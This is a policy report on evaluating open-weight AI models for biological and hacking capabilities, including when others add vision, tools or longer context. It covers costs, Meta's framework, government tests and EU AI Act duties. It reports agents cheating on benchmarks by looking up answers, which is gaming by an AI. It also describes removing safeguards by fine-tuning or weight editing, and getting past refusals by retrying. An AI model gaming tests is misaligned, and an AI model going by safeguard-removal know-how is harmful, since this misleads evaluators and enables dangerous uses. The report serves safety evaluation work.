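Choosing the best of ten noisy scores makes the model look somewhat more capable than it is. If all ten configurations were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The developer can correct for this by retesting the highest-scoring configuration and using only the new score.

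### Checking that the retrofit works

A badly built retrofit can give false reassurance, however many configurations the developer tests. 0xSero's unfinished model had such poor vision that its clicks were no better than guesses. If a retrofit's vision is that poor, a low virology score is almost no evidence of how a well-built version would score.

The developer should try the retrofit on harmless tasks first. A vision version should do about as well on general image tests as retrofits that outsiders have published for similar models, and it should score clearly higher with the images than without them. Its scores on ordinary text questions shouldn't fall. These checks are cheap, and they make it harder for a developer to benefit from careless work.

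Reading the records of test runs also matters. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look less capable than it is. After an expensive set of runs, they also discovered that one scaffold had leaked test answers to the model. Hugging Face reports that roughly 40% of runs on two of its benchmarks had errors in the test environment.

### Narrowing and sharing the work

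Not every retrofit needs testing in every field. Browsing helped gpt-oss in biology but hardly at all in hacking, and software for DNA sequences is unlikely to help with hacking either. If the four additions are web search, a command line, vision and a biology tool, testing all of them in biology but only the first two in hacking requires 20 combinations instead of 32. Vision might still help a model attack a system through its graphical interface, so it would be sensible to do a few trial runs before leaving it out of the hacking tests.

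The token limit can also vary by field. In UK AISI's tests, tokens beyond the usual limit barely improved answers to health questions but raised scores on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%.

Developers can save more by sharing tests. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so it would be wasteful for every developer to make its own. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of practice networks for hacking tests. Developers could also share image encoders and training software, although each new model would still need its own projector. Hugging Face recommends publishing detailed results in a common format, so that others don't have to pay to repeat the same runs.

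Agents can cheat on public tests. Kapoor and colleagues caught some looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The most sensitive biology tests also shouldn't be public. An outside evaluator can keep such tests private and use them for many developers. This would also help because some developers, US AISI notes, have no access to the specialists they need. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for human trials, or government institutes could run them.

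Models far below the frontier need less testing. Tse and colleagues propose simpler tests for them, and US AISI accepts that its practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. For a weak model, a developer could run one combined configuration through the automated tests and stop if the score is very low.

### Two illustrative budgets

The large developer in this example tests ten configurations and pays experts for a new human comparison. The small laboratory uses existing tests and human scores, and tests only the shipped and combined versions. Both budget twice the cost of the hacking suite so that they can cover biology as well. The hours, the laboratory's staff pay rates and its training cost are assumptions.

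| Item | Large developer | Small laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the retrofits | $270,000 (1,000 hours at $250, plus $20,000 of computing) | $10,000 (80 hours at $100, plus $2,000 of computing) |
| Setting up tests and reading records | $100,000 (400 hours at $250) | $4,000 (40 hours at $100) |
| Test runs | $104,000 (ten at $10,400) | $5,600 (two at $2,800) |
| Outside experts | $56,200 (562 hours at $100) | $5,000 (50 hours at $100) |
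| **Total** | **$530,200** | **$24,600** |
| Training cost | $50–100 million | $500,000 |
| Testing as a share of training | 0.5–1.1% | 4.9% |
| Share with a $1.9 million human trial | 2.4–4.9% | 385% |

A developer that released four such models a year would spend about $2.1 million on these tests. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives a similar estimate of perhaps millions of dollars a year for thorough and timely evaluation. The budget excludes malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, and matching that would raise the large developer's total to more than $1.5 million per model.

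Testing all 16 configurations would raise the large developer's bill by only 15%, to about $608,000, so it has little financial reason to skip any of them. The small laboratory's bill would quadruple to about $99,000, or 20% of its training cost. Even the cheaper version would cost too much for some teams. A team that had spent $20,000 to further train another company's model would pay more for the tests than for the training.

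## What do other developers test, and can outsiders fill the gaps?

Meta promises to test its most capable open-weight models with tools and further training that outsiders could add. It judged that this promise didn't apply to Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model released in August 2026, so it reported less than the promised testing. Researchers and government institutes have filled some gaps like this, but they usually test models after release, and the most recent government studies are about hacking.

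### What Meta promises

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its *Frontier AI Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Meta rates the risk in each field as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A model is high risk if its release could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes Meta has described in advance.

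For an open release, Meta intends to test the model it ships and also a version that allows for the tools and scaffolds people could already use to make the model more capable. It also trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate its maximum capability there, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and it may remove refusals. In tests that take many steps, Meta gives the model a scaffold suited to the task and lets it use tokens up to its maximum context length, unless its performance levels off sooner.

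The hacking tests come in two stages. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category gets the lowest rating and no further tests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model would reach 75% by succeeding in 13% of its attempts, so this stage should flag even models that are fairly weak at hacking. Meta provisionally rates a model that reaches 75% in any category as high risk and won't release it before finishing harder tests. One example of a high-risk result is if, in at least one of ten attempts, the model completes an attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms.

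Meta's rules for open releases mention tools, scaffolds and further training, but not vision or a longer context window added by others. A new tool or kind of input can lead Meta to write a new safety report, but only when Meta releases the changed model itself. Meta has done this kind of retesting with its hosted models. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark with added software for coordinating several agents, and the risk ratings stayed the same. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* focuses on the updated model's new capabilities. Running a similar before-and-after test with an addition that outsiders are likely to make would be a small step from there.

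The framework also covers only tools and scaffolds in the "current ecosystem". That is easy to check, but it leaves out anything people invent in the year after release.

### What Meta reported for Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a good personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) dates its release to 10 August 2026. The model reads images, calls tools and has a context window of at least 131,072 tokens, so it already ships with the features that others most often add.

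Meta explains in its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under the company's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

| Question | Meta's framework, for open releases it covers | Muse Glimmer's model card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Meta test dangerous capabilities? | Yes, in all three fields | Yes in chemistry and biology; Meta inferred the other two ratings |
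| With refusals removed? | Possibly, and usually before adding safeguards | Not reported |
| With further training in a dangerous field? | Yes | Not reported |
| With tools and scaffolds? | Yes, including those that others could supply | Not reported for the chemistry and biology tests |
| With added kinds of input? | When Meta adds them | Glimmer has vision built in; use of images in the biology tests not reported |
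| With a longer context window? | Up to the model's own maximum | Not reported |
| Does it mention changes by others? | Yes: tools, scaffolds and further training | Yes: developers should run their own safety tests |

Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* for its methods. That report, which Meta wrote for the hosted model's launch, may well describe the same tests, but it can't show what changes, if any, Meta made to Glimmer.

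Meta inferred that Glimmer's hacking risk was moderate or lower because Muse Spark 1.0 had received that rating and Glimmer is broadly weaker. This inference is quite convincing for the shipped version of Glimmer, but less so for altered versions. Under the framework, hacking tests of a hosted model include scaffolds and tools, but only open models and those that customers can fine-tune also get further training. If Meta tested Muse Spark 1.0 as an ordinary hosted model, then nobody had measured how further training in hacking would affect either model. OpenAI's experience suggests that the omission may not matter much, since further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But Meta could have measured the effect directly with a cheap fine-tuning run on a model of Glimmer's size.

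Meta's definition of Frontier AI has a similar weakness. A model counts if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous, or if Meta used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. So Meta decides whether the strict rules apply partly by comparing an open model with its hosted models. Outsiders can retrain only the open model, unless Meta sells retraining for the hosted ones. A small open model that starts out weaker than Muse Spark might therefore overtake it on one dangerous task after someone modifies it.

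### How Glimmer compares with Gemma, Qwen and Kimi

Meta's main argument for releasing Glimmer concerned marginal risk. It tested three open models by other companies on the same biology and chemistry benchmarks. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card from a company that repackages open models, gives these results among others:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Google's Gemma 4 (31B) | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27B) | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
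| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer did about as well as the two models of its size and worse than the far larger Kimi K3. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran tests based on the obstacles that would stop real attackers, and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

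The comparison supports Meta's claim about marginal risk, at least for the models as Meta tested them, but it doesn't show that the absolute risk is low. All four virology scores are well above the 21.1% that human experts scored on the text-only questions, although Meta's test set may also have included the image questions.

The table also shows that a developer can fill some of the gaps in its rivals' testing. Anyone can now look up a virology score for Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6, regardless of what Google and Alibaba published. Meta may not have got the best performance out of the rival models but, as with gpt-oss, that would have weakened its own case.

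### A larger release: Muse Spark Open

In August, Meta also announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta released the open version, Muse Spark Open, in October. According to عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), an Arabic news report, the model has 816 billion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, and can take in text, images, audio and video. Meta gave it extra safety training because people will run it outside the controls on Meta's own services.

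A model like this already accepts most of the inputs that others might add, so properly testing it as shipped would cover vision and long documents. The main changes left to consider are tools, scaffolds, further training and the removal of refusals. The extra safety training can't replace a test with refusals removed, because outsiders can probably undo much of it.

Muse Spark Open should be a better test of Meta's framework than Glimmer. The framework requires Meta to update a model's safety report when it turns a hosted model into an open one, and Muse Spark 1.2 would presumably have counted as Frontier AI when it was Meta's best model. But by October Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Meta could compare the two and argue that Muse Spark Open fell outside the definition, as it did with Glimmer. The 10²⁶ threshold would rule out that argument if the training was large enough.

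Meta also limits risk by not opening its best models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* cites Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, as saying that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This gives Meta time to learn from a hosted model before it publishes a similar one. Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta's board would be able to set safety criteria for judging releases, as SiliconANGLE reported. The criteria would be more useful if they specified which altered versions of a model have to pass.

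### What Alibaba and DeepSeek had reported by mid-2025

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, reviewed what three leading developers of open models had published about safety tests (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*).

| Developer | What FAR.AI's researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Meta, for its Llama models | Meta had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but didn't report the methods or results |
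| Alibaba, for Qwen 2.5 | A brief test of whether the model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, for R1 and earlier models | No safety evaluations |

As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models after trying to remove the safeguards. A little later, Özcan and colleagues made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

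Both accounts are too old to show what these companies test now. Meta published no results for Llama but has since published benchmark scores for Glimmer, so the other companies may have changed too. Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI and its early access for security partners are good signs, but they don't show which versions of GLM-5.3 the partners tested.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues found no developer that tested its models with the safeguards removed, so they built free software to do it. They tried it on two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

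The software measures two things separately. Accuracy is the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that a model gets right. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. The researchers then multiply the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

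The researchers removed safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly without training. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed after the safeguards were removed, so they had hidden the models' knowledge without erasing it. Accuracy on biology ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

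We can see from these figures why the gap widens with size. Suppose a small model and a large one both comply with 5% of requests before the change and 95% after it. The small model's effective dangerous capability rises from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5, and the large model's rises from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. Yet the two models scored almost the same before the change. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in their real results too. A developer that tested only the released versions might conclude that its larger models were no more dangerous than its smaller ones.

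The measure is crude. A model that guessed at random among four choices would be right 25% of the time, so at 95% compliance it would score 0.24 without any relevant knowledge. The researchers also warn that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, which would make the score too high. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

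Removing refusals by fine-tuning usually made the models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Editing the weights did almost no damage. This difference didn't appear in the multiple-choice scores. A developer that removes refusals by clumsy fine-tuning may therefore test a less capable model than the one attackers will have, and may not notice from its usual benchmarks.

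The toolkit only removes refusals. It doesn't add a browser, vision or a longer context window, so it addresses just one of the gaps in developers' tests. The largest models also need extra work. The toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight H100 chips, but the researchers had to write separate code to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark Open are about twice that size.

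### Government tests of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name of US AISI, does most of the public testing of other developers' open models. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. According to NIST, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 and trailed the leading American models.

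The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, looked more closely at hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

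AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has far fewer practice networks than short tasks. Overall, it estimates the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

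AISI didn't need to remove refusals for this study. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few more tries got past the refusal. This makes hacking much easier for outsiders to test than biology, where most of the Llama models refused over 95% of dangerous requests until someone altered them. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and it expects its results slightly underestimate them. Its setup wasn't the kind of worst-case test it recommends to developers.

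One run on the practice network would cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. Outsiders can therefore afford the computing, but they are short of experts, good test networks and time.

### An outside test before the weights came out

In one recent case, government testers published their results before the planned release of a model's weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

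The two institutes tested K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best hosted models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41. On the practice network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5.

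K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The practice network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result wouldn't meet Meta's example of a high-risk result, despite looking similar.

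K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so again the testers didn't need to remove refusals. But they had only a hosted model, and without the weights they couldn't have trained K3 further or connected an image encoder to it. They also ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

Moonshot's 11-day gap between the two releases gave outsiders enough time for a quick hacking test. They could also have tested K3 with a browser, since adding tools doesn't require the weights. The gap was too short for a laboratory trial, and probably too short for a good vision retrofit even if testers had been given the weights on the first day. A gap of two or three months would allow much more testing and give the developer time to respond to the results.

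| Tester | Models | Configuration | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | With and without safeguards; no tools | About 7 to 12 months after release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | As released, in a hacking scaffold; no special elicitation | About 4 to 6 weeks after release |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same | About 3 months after release |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Hosted version, in a hacking scaffold | 1 week after the hosted release, 4 days before the planned release of the weights |

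None of these tests added vision or a longer context window. Baseten had added vision to GLM-5.2 by 19 July, in the first public retrofit, at about the time AISI published its study of the original model. Testers who start when the weights are released will often be testing a version that others have already begun to modify.

Outsiders also choose which models to test. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the best open model at hacking. This makes sense with limited staff, but it leaves out slightly weaker models that could become more dangerous with the right additions. The number of candidates is also growing. Around the time of Muse Spark Open, the French company Mistral released Large 4, which TechCentral.ie describes as a trillion-parameter model. None of the three government studies tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon,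 and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about anything but hacking.

### What can late results still change?

A developer that learns of a danger after release can publish a safer model as well as halt downloads. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a good replacement may make people abandon the dangerous model sooner. This should work on ordinary users, who want the best model available, but won't work on an attacker who wants the dangerous one.

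Hosting companies can also drop a model or watch for misuse. This helps because many people use open models through a cloud service instead of running them at home. Muse Spark Open is available through Google, Amazon and Nebius, among others. But Meta also adapted the model to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, so an attacker doesn't need a cloud service.

Late tests are probably most useful to defenders. If open models trail the best hosted ones by four to seven months, companies have about that long to repair their systems before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the hosted models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same delay would put open models at that level between August and November 2026. That estimate gives defenders a reason to hurry, although AISI warns that its figures can't be used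 to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. Defenders have less room to respond this way to biological threats, because new vaccines and better disease surveillance take months or years, while a software flaw can often be repaired in days.

Late results can also help a developer decide what to remove from the next model's training data or which retrofits to test before releasing it. They show what existing open models can do, which every argument from marginal risk depends on. Meta's case for Glimmer, for example, would have been much weaker without scores for Gemma, Qwen and Kimi.

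The formula for the value of a test gives a rough estimate of what is lost by waiting until after release. With the earlier invented numbers, a test before release avoided an expected $100 million of harm and false alarms cost $49 million, leaving a net benefit of $51 million before testing costs. If a warning after release can prevent only a fifth of the harm, a late test avoids $20 million, but its false alarms cost almost nothing because the model is already out and people keep its benefits. The late test can therefore be well worth running, although in this example it achieves less than half as much as the early one. The comparison would favour late tests if early ones raised many false alarms, and would favour early tests even more if the harm came soon after release.

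## What do the European Union's rules require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, whether or not they publish the weights. It does not require a specific test for models to which others have added vision or a longer context window. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must also test with tools that people already use with similar models, and they have good reason to test with vision too. People who modify a model rarely take on these duties, because the computation they use is usually thousands of times below the threshold.

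### Which models count as having systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, can also designate a model trained with fewer.

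The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for some large language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model with 120 billion parameters would pass 10²⁵ after about 14 trillion tokens. One with 30 billion parameters, the size of Muse Glimmer, would need about 56 trillion, which is more than the 36 trillion in the largest training set among the Commission's examples. Models divided into experts, such as GLM-5.2, use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need more tokens to pass the threshold than the formula suggests. Some capable open models may therefore fall below it. Their developers have no duty under the Act to test for dangerous capabilities unless the model rivals the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it.

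A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It can argue that the model still isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's inputs, expected tool use and expected context length. Outsiders often add these features, but the guidelines don't explain whether "expected" includes their additions. The Commission doesn't accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

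What counts as "most advanced" changes as models improve, so an open model that trails the best hosted ones by several months might be able to leave the class. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the code of practice said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act, which RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, sets out the extra duties. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

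Article 55 doesn't mention capabilities that others add to a model, but it does cover risks from the model's "use". The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects that can spread "across the value chain", which includes people who build on the model. A developer therefore can't limit its assessment to what it plans to do with the model itself. The Act leaves the question of how much further it must look to the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines.

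Publishing the weights doesn't remove any of the Article 55 duties. Developers of free and open-source models normally escape three other duties, but all three return if the model has systemic risk:

- keeping technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- giving information about the model to companies that build on it
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

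The duty to inform companies that build on the model could help a careful modifier learn about its capabilities and limits. All open developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, whatever the model's risk.

### What the code of practice says about retrofits

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of systemic-risk models can meet Article 55. Signing is voluntary. عرب 48 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, and PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign.

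A company that hasn't signed the code still has to comply with the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the code, and may ask it for more information and more access to its models. The code is therefore relevant to a model like Muse Spark Open even though Meta hasn't signed it.

The table separates the duties in the code's Safety and Security chapter from its examples.

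| Passage | Duty | Examples only | Does it reach changes by third parties? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recital (b) | None by itself; it guides how to read the duties | None | Yes, for foreseeable software and computing power |
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluate in the "modalities", or kinds of input and output, relevant to the risk | Question sets, red-teaming, human trials | Unclear for added vision |
| Appendix 3.2 | Match attackers' elicitation and the model's expected use | Scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, more computation | Yes for known tools and scaffolds; arguably for vision |
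| Measure 4.1 | Leave a suitable safety margin | Allowing for later capability gains or weak elicitation | Yes, but it sets no size |
| Measure 5.1 | Make safeguards robust enough for the way the developer releases the model | Resisting fine-tuning attacks; delaying the weights | Yes for removing safeguards; not for new abilities |
| Measure 7.2 | Report foreseeable conditions that would undermine the case for release | None | Yes, though it requires reporting, not testing |
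| Measures 3.5 and 7.6 | Monitor the model after release and update the report | Watching software repositories; noting new tools | Yes, but only after release |

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to requiring tests with features that others may add. The techniques it lists are only examples, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also treats them that way. But signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios. Their elicitation must also match the model's expected use. This includes integrations "currently used for similar models" if signatories know of them and can't rule out a similar use of their own model.

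The developer of an open-weight model can almost never rule out that others will add tools to it. If people already connect similar models to web search or a terminal, the developer has to test with equivalent tools, even if it releases the model without any. Like the earlier foreseeability criterion based on similar models, this rule does not cover additions that nobody has made yet.

### Does the code cover vision and longer context?

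The wording fits vision less well. The rule on similar models concerns integrations into AI systems, and the Act's preamble (on artificialintelligenceact.eu) distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A scaffold that sends photographs to a separate vision model is clearly part of a system, but a trained projector could count as part of a system or as a change to the model.

The rule on matching attackers is a better argument for testing vision. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". If an attacker can download a finished vision adapter for a similar model, or train one for about $2,000, that range arguably includes vision.

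Measure 3.2 also gives some support to testing a text-only model with vision that others may add, because it refers to the modalities relevant to the risk, not those the developer supports. Photographs, for example, are relevant to fixing failed experiments. A developer could reply that the measure concerns "the model's capabilities" and that a text-only model has no capabilities with images. Under the code, signatories should interpret it in light of its purpose, which favours the broader reading, but that reading is not settled.

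The chapter never mentions context window length, so only the general elicitation rules could require a developer to test a longer window. They would require it if attackers were likely to use a longer window or people already used one with similar models.

Signatories also have to give their evaluation teams enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. That could be enough for a simple vision retrofit, since umans-ai published one within 12 days of a model's release.

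### Margins, comparisons and open release

A signatory's safety margin has to allow for changes in the sources of risk. The code lists access to tools and the ability to process images among the possible sources, so a developer that didn't allow for capabilities that others may add would have trouble defending its margin. But signatories choose their own risk levels, and the code doesn't require a specific gap between a model's score and the limit. Özcan and colleagues complain that developers lack shared standards. The code partly addresses this by prescribing a process, but it doesn't set a common threshold.

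Before release, signatories also have to make sure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". This is demanding for open models, because two of the code's remedies for unacceptable risk, withdrawing and recalling the model, can't undo an open release. A developer that expects additions by others to make its model's risks unacceptable within months should therefore act before publishing the weights.

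When a company reviews its overall safety framework, the code requires it to consider how people are expected to use its models over the next 12 months. This is the closest the code comes to setting a fixed look-ahead period. The code doesn't apply the period directly to tests of individual models, but 12 months would be a reasonable choice there too.

Signatories can skip independent outside tests if a model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A text-only model might pass by matching the scores of a text-only reference model, even though adding vision would improve it more. A careful developer would compare the two with the same likely additions.

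Very little in the chapter applies only to open models. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. One of the suggested safeguards is to offer hosted access before publishing the weights, but signatories don't have to do this.

### When does a modifier become responsible?

Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version, with a provider's legal duties. The Commission's guidelines limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

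The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Modifiers often don't know the original model's total. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a company further trains a systemic-risk model with 120 billion parameters on one billion tokens, and doesn't know how much computation the original took. By the Commission's formula, the company uses

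6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the company has used roughly 1/4,600 of it. The company would have to train on about 4.6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, with invented token counts.

| Change to the 120-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
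| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting a browser or terminal without training | 0 | 0 |
| Training a vision projector on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | At most 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/46,000 |
| Further training on 1 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,600 |
| Extending the context window with 3 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1/1,500 |
| Spending $1 million on H100 chips at $3 an hour | 5.9 × 10²³ | 18% |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 108% |

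The $1 million row uses the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an H100. On those assumptions, even the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined could stay far below the threshold if it spent only $1 million. Reaching the threshold would cost about $5.6 million at the same price.

These are also the lowest thresholds a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could have. A modifier that knows the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations can use five times as much computation before it becomes a provider.

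When a developer combines existing weights into a model, the guidelines count the computation that went into those weights. The earlier training of a borrowed image encoder might therefore count towards a modification that adds vision, which would raise the figure. Encoders are usually much smaller than the language models they're added to, so this probably wouldn't bring a typical modification near the threshold.

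The word "indicative" leaves the Commission some room to treat a dangerous modification as a significant change even if it took little compute. The Commission seems unlikely to do so often. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

### What is left to the original developer?

For systemic-risk models, the original developer still appears to have some responsibility for changes below the threshold. The Commission justifies shifting duties to those who make large changes partly on the ground that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes affect systemic risk. It does not say the same about smaller changes, which suggests that the developer should consider them in its own assessment, as far as they are foreseeable.

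Suppose a signatory releases a text-only model with systemic risk, and six weeks later a small company publishes a version with vision. The signatory should already have allowed for likely additions in its tests or safety margin. If vision could foreseeably undermine its case for releasing the model, it should have reported that too. Once it learns about the new version, it may have to update its report. The small company has none of these duties.

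The rules assign responsibility for foreseeing the change, but they don't require anyone to test the finished combination before the small company publishes it. The original developer may have tested a different vision adapter, or only estimated the effect. By the time the developer updates its report, people may have already downloaded the new version.

The rules also have clearer gaps:

- Many open models may fall below 10²⁵ operations. Unless such a model counts as having systemic risk for another reason, neither its developer nor someone who adds vision has to assess that risk.
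- Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line. That covers Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, but not gpt-oss, which came out three days after the cutoff.
- The Act's duties for providers depend on supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, so they may not apply to a hobbyist.
- Several groups could modify a model one after another. If six groups each used a fifth of the threshold amount, together they would exceed it, but none would do so alone. The guidelines don't explain how to treat such a chain.

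Tools raise a separate problem because connecting them to a model usually takes no further training. Someone who connects them commercially may have duties as the provider of an AI system, but those duties depend largely on what the system is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. The provider of a general research assistant with a browser might therefore have few duties, even if the browser made the underlying model more dangerous.

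### Would a test of changed behaviour work better?

Computation measures the work that went into a modification rather than its effect. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators could instead measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. It also describes proxies that regulators could use, such as the amount of computation or data used in the modification.

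Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. But the European Commission (2025) has acknowledged that the centre's work informed the guidelines. The Commission's indicative test uses a proxy, computation, that is much easier to check.

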